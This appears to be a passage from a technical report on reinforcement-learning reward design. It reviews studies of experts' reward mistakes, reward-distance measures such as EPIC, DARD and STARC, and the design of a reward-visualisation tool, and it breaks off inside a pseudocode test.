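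About 30% of the experts mentioned rewards accumulating or how often the agent would visit each state. Participant 23, one of them, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would rather collect reward at the water than look for food. Yet the reward Booth and colleagues report for participant 23 gives +0.5 for that state. They found this reward valid for adjacent corners and invalid for opposite ones, which agrees with the table. Knowing that rewards accumulate was not enough here, because the expert still needed to calculate the total.

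Booth and colleagues conclude that experts wrote invalid rewards mainly because they neglected how reward accumulates. They base this on a thematic analysis, summarising every statement in the transcripts and grouping the 990 summaries into themes. The cases they quote support the conclusion, but the totals are not enough to confirm it. Twenty-five experts ranked states by goodness and only 16 rewards were invalid, so at least nine of those experts still wrote a valid reward. Some of the failures may also come from the discount factor, since the validity test used the one each expert had chosen, and heavy discounting makes a distant meal worth less.

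Knox and Stone found in 2015, as cited by Booth and colleagues, that people with no training in the field also make this mistake when they teach an agent by giving it feedback. In his slides, Knox asks whether the word "reward" is harming reward design. In everyday life people give a reward for something good, but in reinforcement learning a reward is one term in a long sum, and a state that is good in itself may need a reward of zero.

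### Rewards that suit only one learner

Many experts kept editing after they had found a valid reward. A reward is valid if the best policy under it is the right one, but a particular algorithm may still fail to find that policy in the time available. An expert who tests with one algorithm can therefore tune the reward to suit that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data closely but does badly on new data.

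Their definition compares two rewards. Let D₁ be the learning contexts (algorithms, settings and environments) in which the designer tested, D the wider range of contexts that D₁ comes from, and M the task metric. A reward r₁ is overfitted to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which both of these hold:

E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]

E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

In words, r₁ gives better agents than r₂ where the designer tested it and worse ones on average elsewhere.

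Booth and colleagues built 5,196 rewards from nine values between −1 and 1, leaving out some that obviously set the wrong task. They trained agents on each reward with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return from every action in every state. They varied the discount factor γ and the learning rate α, which controls how far each new experience shifts the table. Then they ranked the rewards by the total number of steps without hunger over 2,000 training runs, averaged over ten agents, and checked whether the ranking changed with γ or α.

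They also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks. DDQN replaces Q-learning's table with a network, while PPO and A2C train a network to choose actions directly. These algorithms take minutes to train each agent, so the comparison used only the 107 rewards that the experts had tried and that were valid in easy layouts.

Kendall's tau measures how closely the two rankings agree, based on how many pairs of rewards they put in the same order. It is 1 if they agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none.

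| Learning contexts compared | Rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

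These correlations are very low. With a tau of 0.07, a reward that beats another at γ = 0.99 has about a 53% chance of also beating it at γ = 0.8, barely better than a coin toss. The comparisons between algorithms use only 107 rewards, so they are less precise. A weak correlation could go unnoticed, but a strong one would have shown up.

The most striking case is the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. In 5,000 runs totaling a million steps, agents trained with DDQN spent an average of 232,055 steps without hunger, while agents trained with A2C spent 107. Booth and colleagues picked this reward because the gap was so large, and the averages came from only ten agents, so the gap was probably partly luck. When they trained another 30 agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 steps for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The gap was roughly half as large, but DDQN's average was still about nine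 times A2C's.

Luck also affects the rankings, since many of the 5,196 rewards may be about equally good and ten agents are too few to rank them reliably. This lowers tau even without overfitting. The discount factor γ is part of the definition of the return as well as a setting of the learner, so changing it can change which policy is best. Some rewards therefore probably moved in the ranking because they now define a different task. Booth and colleagues treat γ as a setting because designers usually choose it to help the algorithm. The comparisons of learning rates and algorithms avoid this problem, and they gave equally low correlations.

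The winner at γ = 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], did hold up well across discount factors. When Booth and colleagues ran 1,000 more trials in each setting, it did about as well as the original winner at γ = 0.5 and clearly better than the one at γ = 0.8. This reward doesn't depend on thirst. It is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05, and because every run has the same length, neither the scaling nor the shift affects which policy is best. At the higher learning rate, however, it averaged about 54,000 steps without hunger, against 77,000 for [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05].

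Overfitted rewards also make it hard to compare algorithms fairly. Suppose researchers tune a reward while testing their new algorithm, then run an older algorithm on the same reward and it does worse. The older algorithm may be worse, or the reward may not suit it. They face the same problem when they remove one part of their algorithm to see whether it mattered. Performance may drop only because they tuned the reward with that part in place.

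### Did the experts overfit?

The 5,196 rewards show only that overfitting is possible. To test whether experts actually overfit, Booth and colleagues trained new agents with DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward each expert had tried, using the same standard settings for everyone. They counted an expert as overfitting if an earlier reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 steps without hunger with any of the three algorithms. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in easy layouts, 15 (68%) met this criterion.

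With DDQN, Participant 20's early attempt, [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], averaged 138,092 steps without hunger, but the expert submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged 1,031. The submitted reward is 100 times [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is not far from the early attempt. Multiplying by 100 doesn't change the task, so the size of the numbers probably caused much of the drop. Several experts thought about scale but couldn't always say why. Participant 25 had "heard that reward scaling is pretty important", which Booth and colleagues class as folklore.

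The 68% figure comes from a looser test than the formal definition of overfitting requires. By that definition, an overfitted reward must do better than the alternative in the expert's own context, but the test did not use the experts' own algorithms and settings, so a submission could fail because it was a poor choice everywhere. An expert also counted as overfitting even if just one of three algorithms favoured an earlier reward, and the threshold of 20,000 is only 2% of the million training steps. In an appendix, Booth and colleagues apply a stricter test that averages each reward's performance over all three algorithms. By that measure, 11 of 24 experts (46%) had overfitted. The safest reading is that about half of the experts tried and abandoned a reward that was clearly better across the three algorithms than the one they submitted.

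### Beyond one small grid

These results come from a single gridworld, and 29 of the 30 experts were students who had an hour for the task. People who work on a reward for months may catch more of their mistakes. On the other hand, the task was unusually easy, because the experts had only four numbers to choose, the screen displayed the known metric throughout, and anyone could have copied a correct reward from the instructions. Booth and colleagues point out that specifying the metric is itself a challenge in many real tasks, and their method would not work in those tasks.

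Later work supports the finding that experts misjudge rewards, though on small samples. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) tested 11 practitioners on the same grid. Booth and Knox are among the co-authors, so it is not an independent replication. Participants saw 12 trajectories ranked by preference. They then compared pairs of rewards, taken or rescaled from the earlier study's data, and picked the one they thought would train the better agent. With only the rewards to go on, they were right 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than guessing. One said it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

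When the participants also saw a score for how well each reward's ranking of the trajectories matched the preferred ranking, they chose correctly 93% of the time. The trajectories had been available all along, so the participants had been missing the sum of the rewards along each one. The 65% does not estimate how often practitioners go wrong in general, because the pairs deliberately included rewards that ranked states by immediate goodness. Three of the 11 participants made no mistakes even without the score.

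*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a study on a harder task, Lunar Lander, in which an agent steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The reward has eight components on very different scales. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, weighted these components to match an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Five saw the return that their weights gave each clip, and the other six also saw an overall score for agreement with the expert. Agents trained on the first group's final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time, compared with 63% for the second group's.

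The 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is what one perfect reward and four useless ones would produce. So most of the five probably failed outright, after adjusting their weights about 50 times each. They never trained an agent during the session, so they could not have overfitted to a learning algorithm. They could also see the returns for each pair and check them against the expert's choice. Their failure therefore differs from that of participant 25, who never added up the rewards. With eight weights, a change that corrects one pair can make another wrong, and 15 pairs are hard to track by eye.

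## What does a plot of reward against state variables show, and what does it hide?

Eight weights on different scales are hard to judge from a formula. A plot lets a designer see what the formula does in thousands of states, without an agent or any training. The designer chooses one or two state variables, holds the others fixed, evaluates the reward at evenly spaced values and draws the result. One variable gives a curve, and two give a heat map, in which colour represents the reward. A heat map with 100 values on each axis takes 10,000 evaluations, which is almost instant for a short formula. Plotting the reward components separately, on the same scale, shows how much each contributes to the total.

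Some rewards depend on the move as well as the state. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) plots such rewards as gridworld heat maps, with four triangles, one for each direction, and a circle in every cell. Each triangle's colour shows the reward for leaving the cell in that direction, and the circle's colour shows the reward for staying.

### Reading the shapes

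| Shape | Possible fault | Harmless if |
|---|---|---|
| Flat region | The agent gets no guidance there, or the reward ignores a variable that matters | The designer wants a sparse reward, or the variable is irrelevant |
| Peak away from the goal | The agent earns more by staying there | The agent can never reach it |
| Jump | A mistake in units or in how the simulator stores a variable | The event itself is sudden, such as a collision |
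| Slope in the wrong direction | A sign error | It comes from potential-based shaping |
| One component spans nearly the whole range of the total | The other components hardly affect the agent | That outcome really does matter so much more |

A flat plot can reveal a faulty reward, but it can also come from plotting a sound reward on too coarse a grid. Rudner, Pong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* that if the reward is 1 exactly at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and positions are continuous, an agent whose movements involve chance will almost surely never earn anything. The usual solution is to reward a small region around the goal. In PointMass, one of Gleave and colleagues' tasks, an agent moves along a line and earns 1 within 0.05 of the origin. But a plot of this reward at 100 evenly spaced positions from −10 to 10 is completely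 flat, because the two positions nearest the origin are about 0.1 away from it.

A reward can also slope the wrong way without changing the best policy. Gleave and colleagues print a formula for a shaped version of this reward that adds |x′| − |x|, where x and x′ are the positions before and after a step. This term rewards the agent for moving away from the origin, which looks like a sign error. Without discounting, however, it is potential-based shaping, so the best policy stays the same. The term still encourages the agent to move in the wrong direction while it is learning.

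In *Lucy-SKG*, Moschopoulos, Lazaridis and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to play Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football, and drew contour plots of existing reward components over the arena. One component rewarded a car for lining up with the ball and the goal. Its plot was beam-shaped because the component ignored the car's distance from the ball. They also noticed that a reward for accelerating the ball ignored direction, so the agent could earn it by hitting the ball towards its own goal.

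To fix the first fault, they multiplied alignment by closeness and took the square root. Averaging would give a car with an alignment of 1 and a closeness of 0 a score of 0.5, but the new rule gives it 0. They also kept the components that measure the state of play between −1 and 1, so that none could dominate the others just because of its units. Lucy-SKG beat the two highest-ranked bots for the game, but it also used new training methods, so we can't tell from its wins how much the plots helped.

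### An error that a plot exposes

Suppose a motor has to balance a pole and the reward is r = −θ², where θ is the pole's angle from upright in radians. The simulator stores θ as a number from 0 to 2π, which makes the reward wrong for leans to one side, even though the formula looks as if it is zero when the pole is upright and falls as the pole leans. A pole that leans 0.001 radians to one side has θ = 0.001 and gets a reward of almost 0, but the same lean to the other side gives θ ≈ 6.282 and a reward of about −39.5. Hanging straight down, at θ = π, the pole gets about −9.9, which is much better than the reward for the second upright pose.

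Plotting r against θ from 0 to 2π makes the error easy to see. The two ends of the axis are the same pose, so the curve should fall to its lowest point at π and rise back to 0. Instead it falls across the whole range, from 0 to −39.5. The designer can convert the angle to the range from −π to π before squaring it, or use r = cos θ − 1, which is 0 at both ends and −2 at π.

The cause would be harder to find after training. A steady lean of 0.1 radians to the low-penalty side reduces the reward by only 0.01 per step, while a wobble across the upright position reduces it by almost 40. A well-trained agent would therefore probably hold the pole at a slight tilt, and a designer could easily blame the learning algorithm.

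The plot is useful only if it covers the values the simulator produces. A plot of −θ² from −π to π shows a parabola with no visible flaw, but it omits the reward for any angles the simulator produces outside that range.

### An error that a plot hides

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal. On every step it earns r = 1/(1 + d), where d is its distance from the goal. Reaching the goal earns a bonus of 10 and ends the run. The plot looks the way a designer would hope, with the reward rising smoothly from 0.09 at a distance of ten to 1 at the goal and no flat regions, false peaks or wrong slopes.

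An agent that starts ten units away and moves one unit per step earns about 1.9 on the way, 1 for the last step and the bonus of 10, for a total of 12.9. An agent that stops at d = 0.1 earns 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 per step, or about 182 over 200 steps, so the best policy is never to arrive. Participant 25's reward in the Hungry-Thirsty task failed in the same way.

A plot of cumulative return against time shows this. The direct run's return jumps to 12.9 at step 10, when the run ends. The hovering run's return is only 2.8 by then, but it passes 12.9 at step 22 and keeps rising. Arriving would give the higher return only if the bonus exceeded about 181, or more if runs can last longer than 200 steps. Discounting makes arriving the better choice only if γ is below about 0.92. Rewarding the change in 1/(1 + d) instead of its value, as potential-based shaping does, solves the problem because 1/(1 + d)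 doesn't change while the agent hovers in one place.

The designer has to think of hovering before drawing the second curve. One clue in the reward plot is that the reward is positive everywhere. For any state with positive reward where the agent can stay, the designer can multiply that reward by the number of steps in a run and compare the result with the bonus.

Runs should start in the same state when their returns are compared. Potential-based shaping shifts each return by the potential of the first state, so two runs with different starts can swap ranks even though the task is the same. Gleave and colleagues tested a distance between rewards based only on the correlation between their returns. On PointMass, where the starting position varies, the distance between two rewards with the same best policy was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

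### Slices through many dimensions

A heat map plots reward against two state variables and holds the others, of which there may be many, fixed. Suppose a car earns v/30 per step for driving at v metres per second, and loses 3v/30 if a pedestrian is within five metres. With the pedestrian fixed 50 metres away, the reward rises from 0 when the car is stationary to 1 at 30 metres per second. With the pedestrian three metres away, it falls from 0 to −2 over the same range. Both curves are correct, but a designer who plots only the first would conclude that driving faster always increases the reward.

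Drawing every slice is impractical. Reacher, a standard simulated robot arm, has 11 state variables, which make 55 pairs. Trying just three values for each of the other nine variables gives 19,683 heat maps per pair, or more than a million in total. But if a reward is a sum of components, two variables can interact only when they appear in the same component, so a designer can find those combinations in the formula and draw slices only for them. This doesn't work for a neural network reward, which may combine all the variables.

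Slices can also pass through states that don't exist. If the state of a robot arm includes both its joint angles and the position of its hand, changing the angles while holding the hand position fixed can give a combination that is physically impossible. The problem is worse for rewards that depend on a move from one state to another. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, count at least 10,000 moves on a ten-by-ten grid if the agent could jump to any cell, but fewer than 400 if it moves one cell at a time.

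Strange reward values for physically impossible moves do not necessarily harm training. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) built a reward that was correct for every physically possible move and random noise for all others. In a task of crossing a scene full of bouncing balls, agents trained on this reward had an average return of 12.2, compared with 12.0 for agents trained on the same reward without the noise.

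Gleave and colleagues nevertheless have a reason to look at impossible moves, since these may become possible when the environment changes. Checking them is a sensible precaution for a hand-written formula. But a learned reward was not trained on data from such moves, so a peak there may be meaningless. Marking on the heat map which states real trajectories visit helps the designer tell them apart from unvisited ones.

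### Rewards that look different but set the same task

A gridworld reward that is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere gives a heat map with one bright cell. If we add potential-based shaping, with minus the distance to the goal as the potential and γ = 0.99, a step towards the goal from ten cells away gets a reward of 1.09 and a step away gets −0.89. Every cell on the heat map is now coloured and the goal no longer stands out, but the best policies are the same.

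If the designer wrote the shaping as a separate component, plotting the other components without it solves the problem. When the reward comes from somebody else or from a learning algorithm, nobody may know which part is shaping. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, proposed searching for the simplest equivalent reward and plotting that instead:

r′ = argmin over r̂ ~ r of J(r̂)

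Here r is the original reward, r̂ ~ r means that r̂ differs from r only by potential-based shaping, and J is a cost that is low for rewards that are easy to read. The paper tries two kinds of cost, along with a logarithmic version of each. The sparsity cost is the average size of the reward, E|r|, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The smoothness cost is the average size of the change in reward from one step to the next, which favours rewards whose trend a reader can follow.

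Suppose only arrival earns a reward on a row of cells, and shaping adds 3 to each forward move and subtracts 3 from each backward move, as in Klassen's example. The rewards along the row then have an average size of 3. Removing the shaping returns them all to zero, which minimizes the sparsity cost. In practice the algorithm isn't given the potential, so it adjusts a table or a small neural network by gradient descent until the cost stops falling. The reward r can be any kind of function, because the algorithm only needs to evaluate it.

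Jenner and Gleave tested this on a 10×10 grid. They disguised a simple goal reward with three kinds of shaping, one of them random, and the search recovered something close to the original each time. It also worked for a reward that favoured a diagonal path to the goal, although that reward isn't sparse.

Learned rewards were harder to interpret. Jenner and Gleave trained some from comparisons between trajectories and others from expert demonstrations, using artificial data generated from a known reward. On the grid, both kinds still looked noisy after preprocessing. Potential-based shaping could not account for the remaining noise, so the learned rewards contained real errors.

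Jenner and Gleave also used mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Mountain car has infinitely many possible moves, so they plotted the reward over time during expert runs. Preprocessing made the curves for learned rewards much simpler, though some noise remained. These plots are their main evidence, and they did not test whether people find more errors with the plots. Expert runs are also unlikely to reveal the hovering problem, since an expert doesn't hover. As Jenner and Gleave point out, equivalent rewards can differ in how easy they are to learn from, so an agent trained on the original may behave differently from what the simplified plot suggests.

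### Turning the difference into a number

Gleave and colleagues' own method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), gives the distance between two rewards as a number from 0 to 1. It treats two rewards R_A and R_B as equivalent if there is a positive number λ and a potential Φ such that:

R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Equivalent rewards have the same best policies however the environment moves the agent from state to state. The definition assumes that runs never end, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policies. If a task does end, such as when the agent reaches a goal, the designer must represent the end as a state where the agent stays forever and receives zero reward. Otherwise the comparison would miss the error in the gridworld at the start of this report, where 2 was added to the reward for every step.

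EPIC first removes the shaping from each reward, a step called canonicalisation:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random, and E is the average over these draws. The first term in the brackets is the discounted average reward for leaving s′, the second subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and the third subtracts the discounted average reward over all moves.

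Replacing R with R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) shows why the shaping disappears. Let m be the average potential. The four terms of the formula then change by:

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- −γm + Φ(s)
- −γ²m + γm

These add up to zero, so C(R) is the same with or without the shaping.

The second step takes a sample of moves and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't affect a correlation, so the scale drops out as well. The distance is:

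D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 if the rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

On a 3×3 grid, the EPIC distance was 0 between a sparse reward and a dense one that looked completely different, and 0.27 between two rewards that Gleave and colleagues call Path and Cliff. If every move succeeds, Path and Cliff have the same best policy, so training an agent on each would show no difference. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour that loses 1 unit of reward to stay away from a drop that loses 4.

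Gleave and colleagues also proved that the distance limits the regret, which is the return an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. The regret is at most 16K‖R_A‖D/(1 − γ), where ‖R_A‖ measures the size of the reward and K depends on how well the sampled moves cover those that the best policies make. For a uniform sample, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. On a grid of 100 cells with four actions and γ = 0.99, the bound can therefore reach 64 million times ‖R_A‖D. The regret still vanishes as the distance shrinks to zero, but a bound this loose can't show whether the regret is small or large at a distance of 0.05.

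### The distance depends on where the designer looks

In practice, the distance predicts training results much better than the bound suggests, as long as the sample is good. Gleave and colleagues compared several rewards with the true one in a maze where the agent has to go around a wall. They sampled moves from a random agent, an expert, and a mixture of the two. Then they trained agents on each reward and measured the true return, where values closer to zero are better.

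| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from labelled rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
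| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distance ranks the four learned rewards correctly in every column. Gleave and colleagues designed a further reward, Mirage, to defeat the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A random agent rarely gets there and an expert almost never does, so Mirage looks nearly perfect on both samples. The mixture goes around the wall and then wanders, which is enough to reach that spot.

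Position has only two coordinates, so a heat map can cover the whole maze and would show that peak. A plot along expert trajectories would miss it, as the expert sample did.

### Criticisms and replacements

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates each reward on many impossible moves. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contain no such moves, so a learned reward's values for them are close to arbitrary. Agents trained on the reward with noise on impossible moves did well, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was about 0.64, nearly as large as for an unrelated reward.

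Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws the next states from a model of the environment. On Reacher, with moves sampled from a random agent, EPIC placed a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than one learned from labelled rewards, with distances of 0.165 and 0.182. But agents trained on the first had an average return of only 33, compared with 82 for the second. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050. However, Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works badly if neighbouring moves all have similar rewards. One such reward, very common in robotics, is the negative distance to the goal, measured at short time steps.

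Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), including Gleave, prove in *STARC* that EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies the same way in every environment. They also show that impossible moves can still affect DARD. In their example, three states form a cycle, and every action takes the agent to the next state. Two rewards that are zero on all of these moves define the same task, but DARD gives them a positive distance if they differ on moves that never happen.

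STARC is a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. One version replaces EPIC's formula with:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is now a next state that the environment produces after action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the shaping cancels. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a STARC distance bounds the worst-case regret, measured as a share of the total range of returns, from below as well as above. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small regret.

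Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for STARC, a modest improvement over 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. On Reacher, where they had to estimate the distance from samples, two equivalent rewards came out about 0.9 apart instead of 0. A reward with a second target was 1.26 from the true one, a random reward 1.38 and the opposite reward 1.71, so the order was right even though the distances were too large. A designer could use these estimates to rank several candidates but not to confirm that two rewards are equivalent.

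Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC requires computing the value function V, which can take about as much computation as the training these distances are meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues consider the computation small, since the policy stays fixed and only its value has to be estimated. Nyanhongo and colleagues developed their own distance for cases where a designer has sampled only a small share of the possible moves, which makes the averages in EPIC and DARD unreliable. It adds more averages to the canonicalisation formula so that the shaping cancels better in small samples. In their tests, it was more accurate than EPIC and DARD for identifying which rewards came from the same agent.

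All of these distances compare one reward with another, and a designer who is writing a new reward has no true reward to compare it with. They are still useful for checking an edit. If a designer adds a dense component to speed up learning, a distance of zero from the sparse original shows that the best policies haven't changed. The reward that encouraged hovering would fail this check against a plain bonus for arriving, provided that the sample includes moves near the goal. The designer would still have to compare the returns of individual runs to find out that hovering was the reason.

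## How is a reward-visualisation tool built?

A reward-visualisation tool draws the plots, computes the returns of individual runs and repeats both after every edit to the reward. Existing tools each do part of this. The design below combines their features with precautions against mistakes such as the hovering reward. Nobody has tested the combination, so any step without a named source is a suggestion.

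The running example is the car whose reward rises with its speed, except near a pedestrian. It takes six steps per second, and a run lasts 20 steps.

### A function that returns its parts

Simulators often compute the reward inside the function that moves the world forward, so a designer can't evaluate one without running the other. The tool needs the reward as a pure function, whose output depends only on its inputs and which changes nothing else:

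```
function reward(state, action, next_state):
    u = next_state.speed / 30
    near = next_state.pedestrian_distance < 5
    return { progress:   u,
             pedestrian: -3 * u if near else 0 }
```

Some reward functions break this rule by keeping the previous distance to the goal in a hidden variable, so their plots depend on the order in which the tool evaluates the points. Passing in both the old and the new state removes the need for the variable. The training code should call the same function as the plotting tool, because a separate copy will eventually differ from the original.

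The reward function returns named components so that the tool can draw each one. Deshpande and Schneider (2020) note in *Vizarel* that components are often easier to interpret than the total, since each usually corresponds to a physical quantity. mjlab, a framework for training simulated robots, already defines each reward term as a separate function with its own parameters. If a reward multiplies several factors, as the combined components in Lucy-SKG do, the function should return the factors as well as the product.

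### Realistic states to start from

A sweep, the series of evaluations behind each plot, needs values for the variables it holds fixed. Typing them in by hand tends to produce states that never occur, so it is safer to take them from runs:

```
for each run in scripted_runs + random_runs + recorded_runs:
    add every 20th state of the run to base_states
```

None of these sources requires an agent trained on the new reward. A scripted run follows fixed commands, such as driving at full speed past the pedestrian. For random runs, mjlab can replace the trained policy with a dummy that sends zeros or random actions. Recorded runs can come from people.

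Each source of runs can miss the places where a reward is wrong, as random and expert runs both did with Mirage. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting different kinds of runs, and got theirs from agents partly trained on various rewards. In the Hungry-Thirsty task, scores based on 12 such runs correlated highly with scores based on 1,200. This suggests that variety can make up for a small sample, though the result is about ranking runs in one small gridworld.

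### Sweeping without a full grid

For each base state, the tool sets the chosen variable to a series of values, lets the simulator take one step and records the reward:

```
for each s in base_states:
    for v in 50 values from 0 to 30:
        s1 = copy of s with speed v
        s2 = simulator.step(s1, action)
        curve[s, v] = reward(s1, action, s2)
```

Running the simulator for one step is slower than making up the next state, but it guarantees that the move is physically possible. The starting state also has to be possible. The state variables for the pendulum in Vizarel's examples are sin θ, cos θ and the angular speed. Sweeping sin θ with cos θ fixed would mostly produce states that match no angle, because their squares must add up to 1. The tool should sweep θ instead and compute both from it.

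Trying every combination of values quickly becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. With 50 values per variable, n variables require 50^n evaluations. The times below assume a million evaluations per second.

| Variables | Evaluations in a full grid | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.0025 seconds |
| 6 | About 16 billion | 4.3 hours |
| 11, as in Reacher | About 5 × 10¹⁸ | 155,000 years |

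Even the six-variable grid would be useless to a designer, who can't look at 16 billion numbers. Sampling needs far fewer evaluations. Sweeping each of six variables separately from 1,000 base states takes 1,000 × 6 × 50 = 300,000 evaluations, or 0.3 seconds at the same speed. But a sample can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one state in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 states has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance. The tool should also list the sampled states with the highest rewards, since a trained agent is likely to seek those out.

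A thousand curves per variable are still too many to read, so the tool can average them by taking the mean reward over all base states at each speed. Statisticians call this partial dependence. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) includes a two-variable version for three people walking in a powered exoskeleton. The estimated reward for a gait depends on four parameters, and the plots show it over each pair, averaged over the other two. Each user has a separate row of plots.

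Averages can hide exactly what a designer is looking for. Suppose the pedestrian is within five metres in a third of the base states. The average reward at speed v is then:

(2/3) × v/30 + (1/3) × (−2v/30) = 0

The averaged curve is flat at zero, so speed appears not to matter, although it affects the reward in every base state. Drawing some of the individual curves faintly behind the average would show the effect, as would plotting a separate average for each range of pedestrian distances.

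Another way to handle many variables is to compress them. Kalra, Singh and Jose (2024), in *RLInspect*, plot states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the mixtures of variables along which the states vary most. They acknowledge that the method has drawbacks, but rejected one alternative because it was too slow on large data sets. Compression works for their purpose of seeing which regions an agent has explored, but it is less suited to reward plots. If an axis mixes speed, angle and position, a designer can't see from it which reward term to correct. The plot can also hide a variable that hardly varies but has a large effect on the reward.

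### Linked views

To interpret a point on a curve, a designer needs to see the state it describes. *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) describes a tool that links the plots of a run to a rendering of the environment. Hovering over a time step in one plot shows an image of that state. A line plot shows the reward over time, with a separate plot for each component if the components are available. A designer who sees a spike in one component can then check what the agent was doing at that moment.

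The same link would be useful for sweeps. Clicking a peak in a heat map would render the corresponding state, and an impossible pose would be obvious at once.

If a reward depends on the action, the tool also has to show it for each action. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) draws a gridworld reward as five maps. One map marks every cell where at least one action has a non-zero reward, and the other four show the rewards for moving up, left, down and right. Positive rewards are blue with a plus sign, negative ones are red with a minus sign, and stronger colours mean larger magnitudes. Separate maps take more space than drawing four triangles in each cell, but they make it easier to spot a single action whose reward has the wrong sign.

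### Replaying runs

Sweeps show the reward for single steps, so the tool also has to replay whole runs and display the running return:

```
total = 0
for each step t of the run, with s, a, s2:
    parts = reward(s, a, s2)
    total = total + gamma^t * sum(parts)
    show the image, parts and total
```

The car's reward looks sensible on a heat map of speed against pedestrian distance, because slowing down near the pedestrian reduces the penalty per step. But suppose the car has to cover ten metres within range of the pedestrian. At 30 metres per second this takes two steps, each with a reward of −2. At 6 metres per second it takes ten steps, each with a reward of −0.4. The total is −4 both times, so the penalty gives the car no reason to slow down, and slowing down leaves less time to earn reward on the open road.

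The designer might replace the penalty with 10(v/30)², which grows faster than speed does. The table gives the undiscounted returns over 20 steps, ignoring the time needed to brake.

| Run | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed past the pedestrian | 14 | 0 |
| 6 metres per second past the pedestrian | 6 | 8 |
| Stop before the pedestrian and wait | 5 | 5 |

Because the reward is a pure function, the tool can score old recordings with a new formula without simulating them again. Viewers that only display stored rewards can't do this. For example, the viewer for MineRL, a collection of environments and recorded play based on the video game Minecraft, steps through a run and shows what the player saw, the action and the reward received. This is enough to inspect the original reward, but scoring the run with an edited reward would need new code.

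### Comparing versions and saving tests

To compare two versions of a reward, the tool evaluates both on the same states and plots the difference. For the car, the difference is zero wherever the pedestrian is more than five metres away, so the edit did not change the reward for ordinary driving. Within five metres, the revised reward is slightly higher below 9 metres per second and lower above it, by 7 per step at full speed.

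Rescaling the reward can produce a large difference without changing the task, so the tool should also list the pairs of runs that have swapped places in the ranking. In the car example, the full-speed run drops from first to last.

When a designer finds a fault, the runs that revealed it can become an automatic test:

```
test "slowing down beats speeding past":
    slow = load("slow_pass")
    fast = load("fast_pass")
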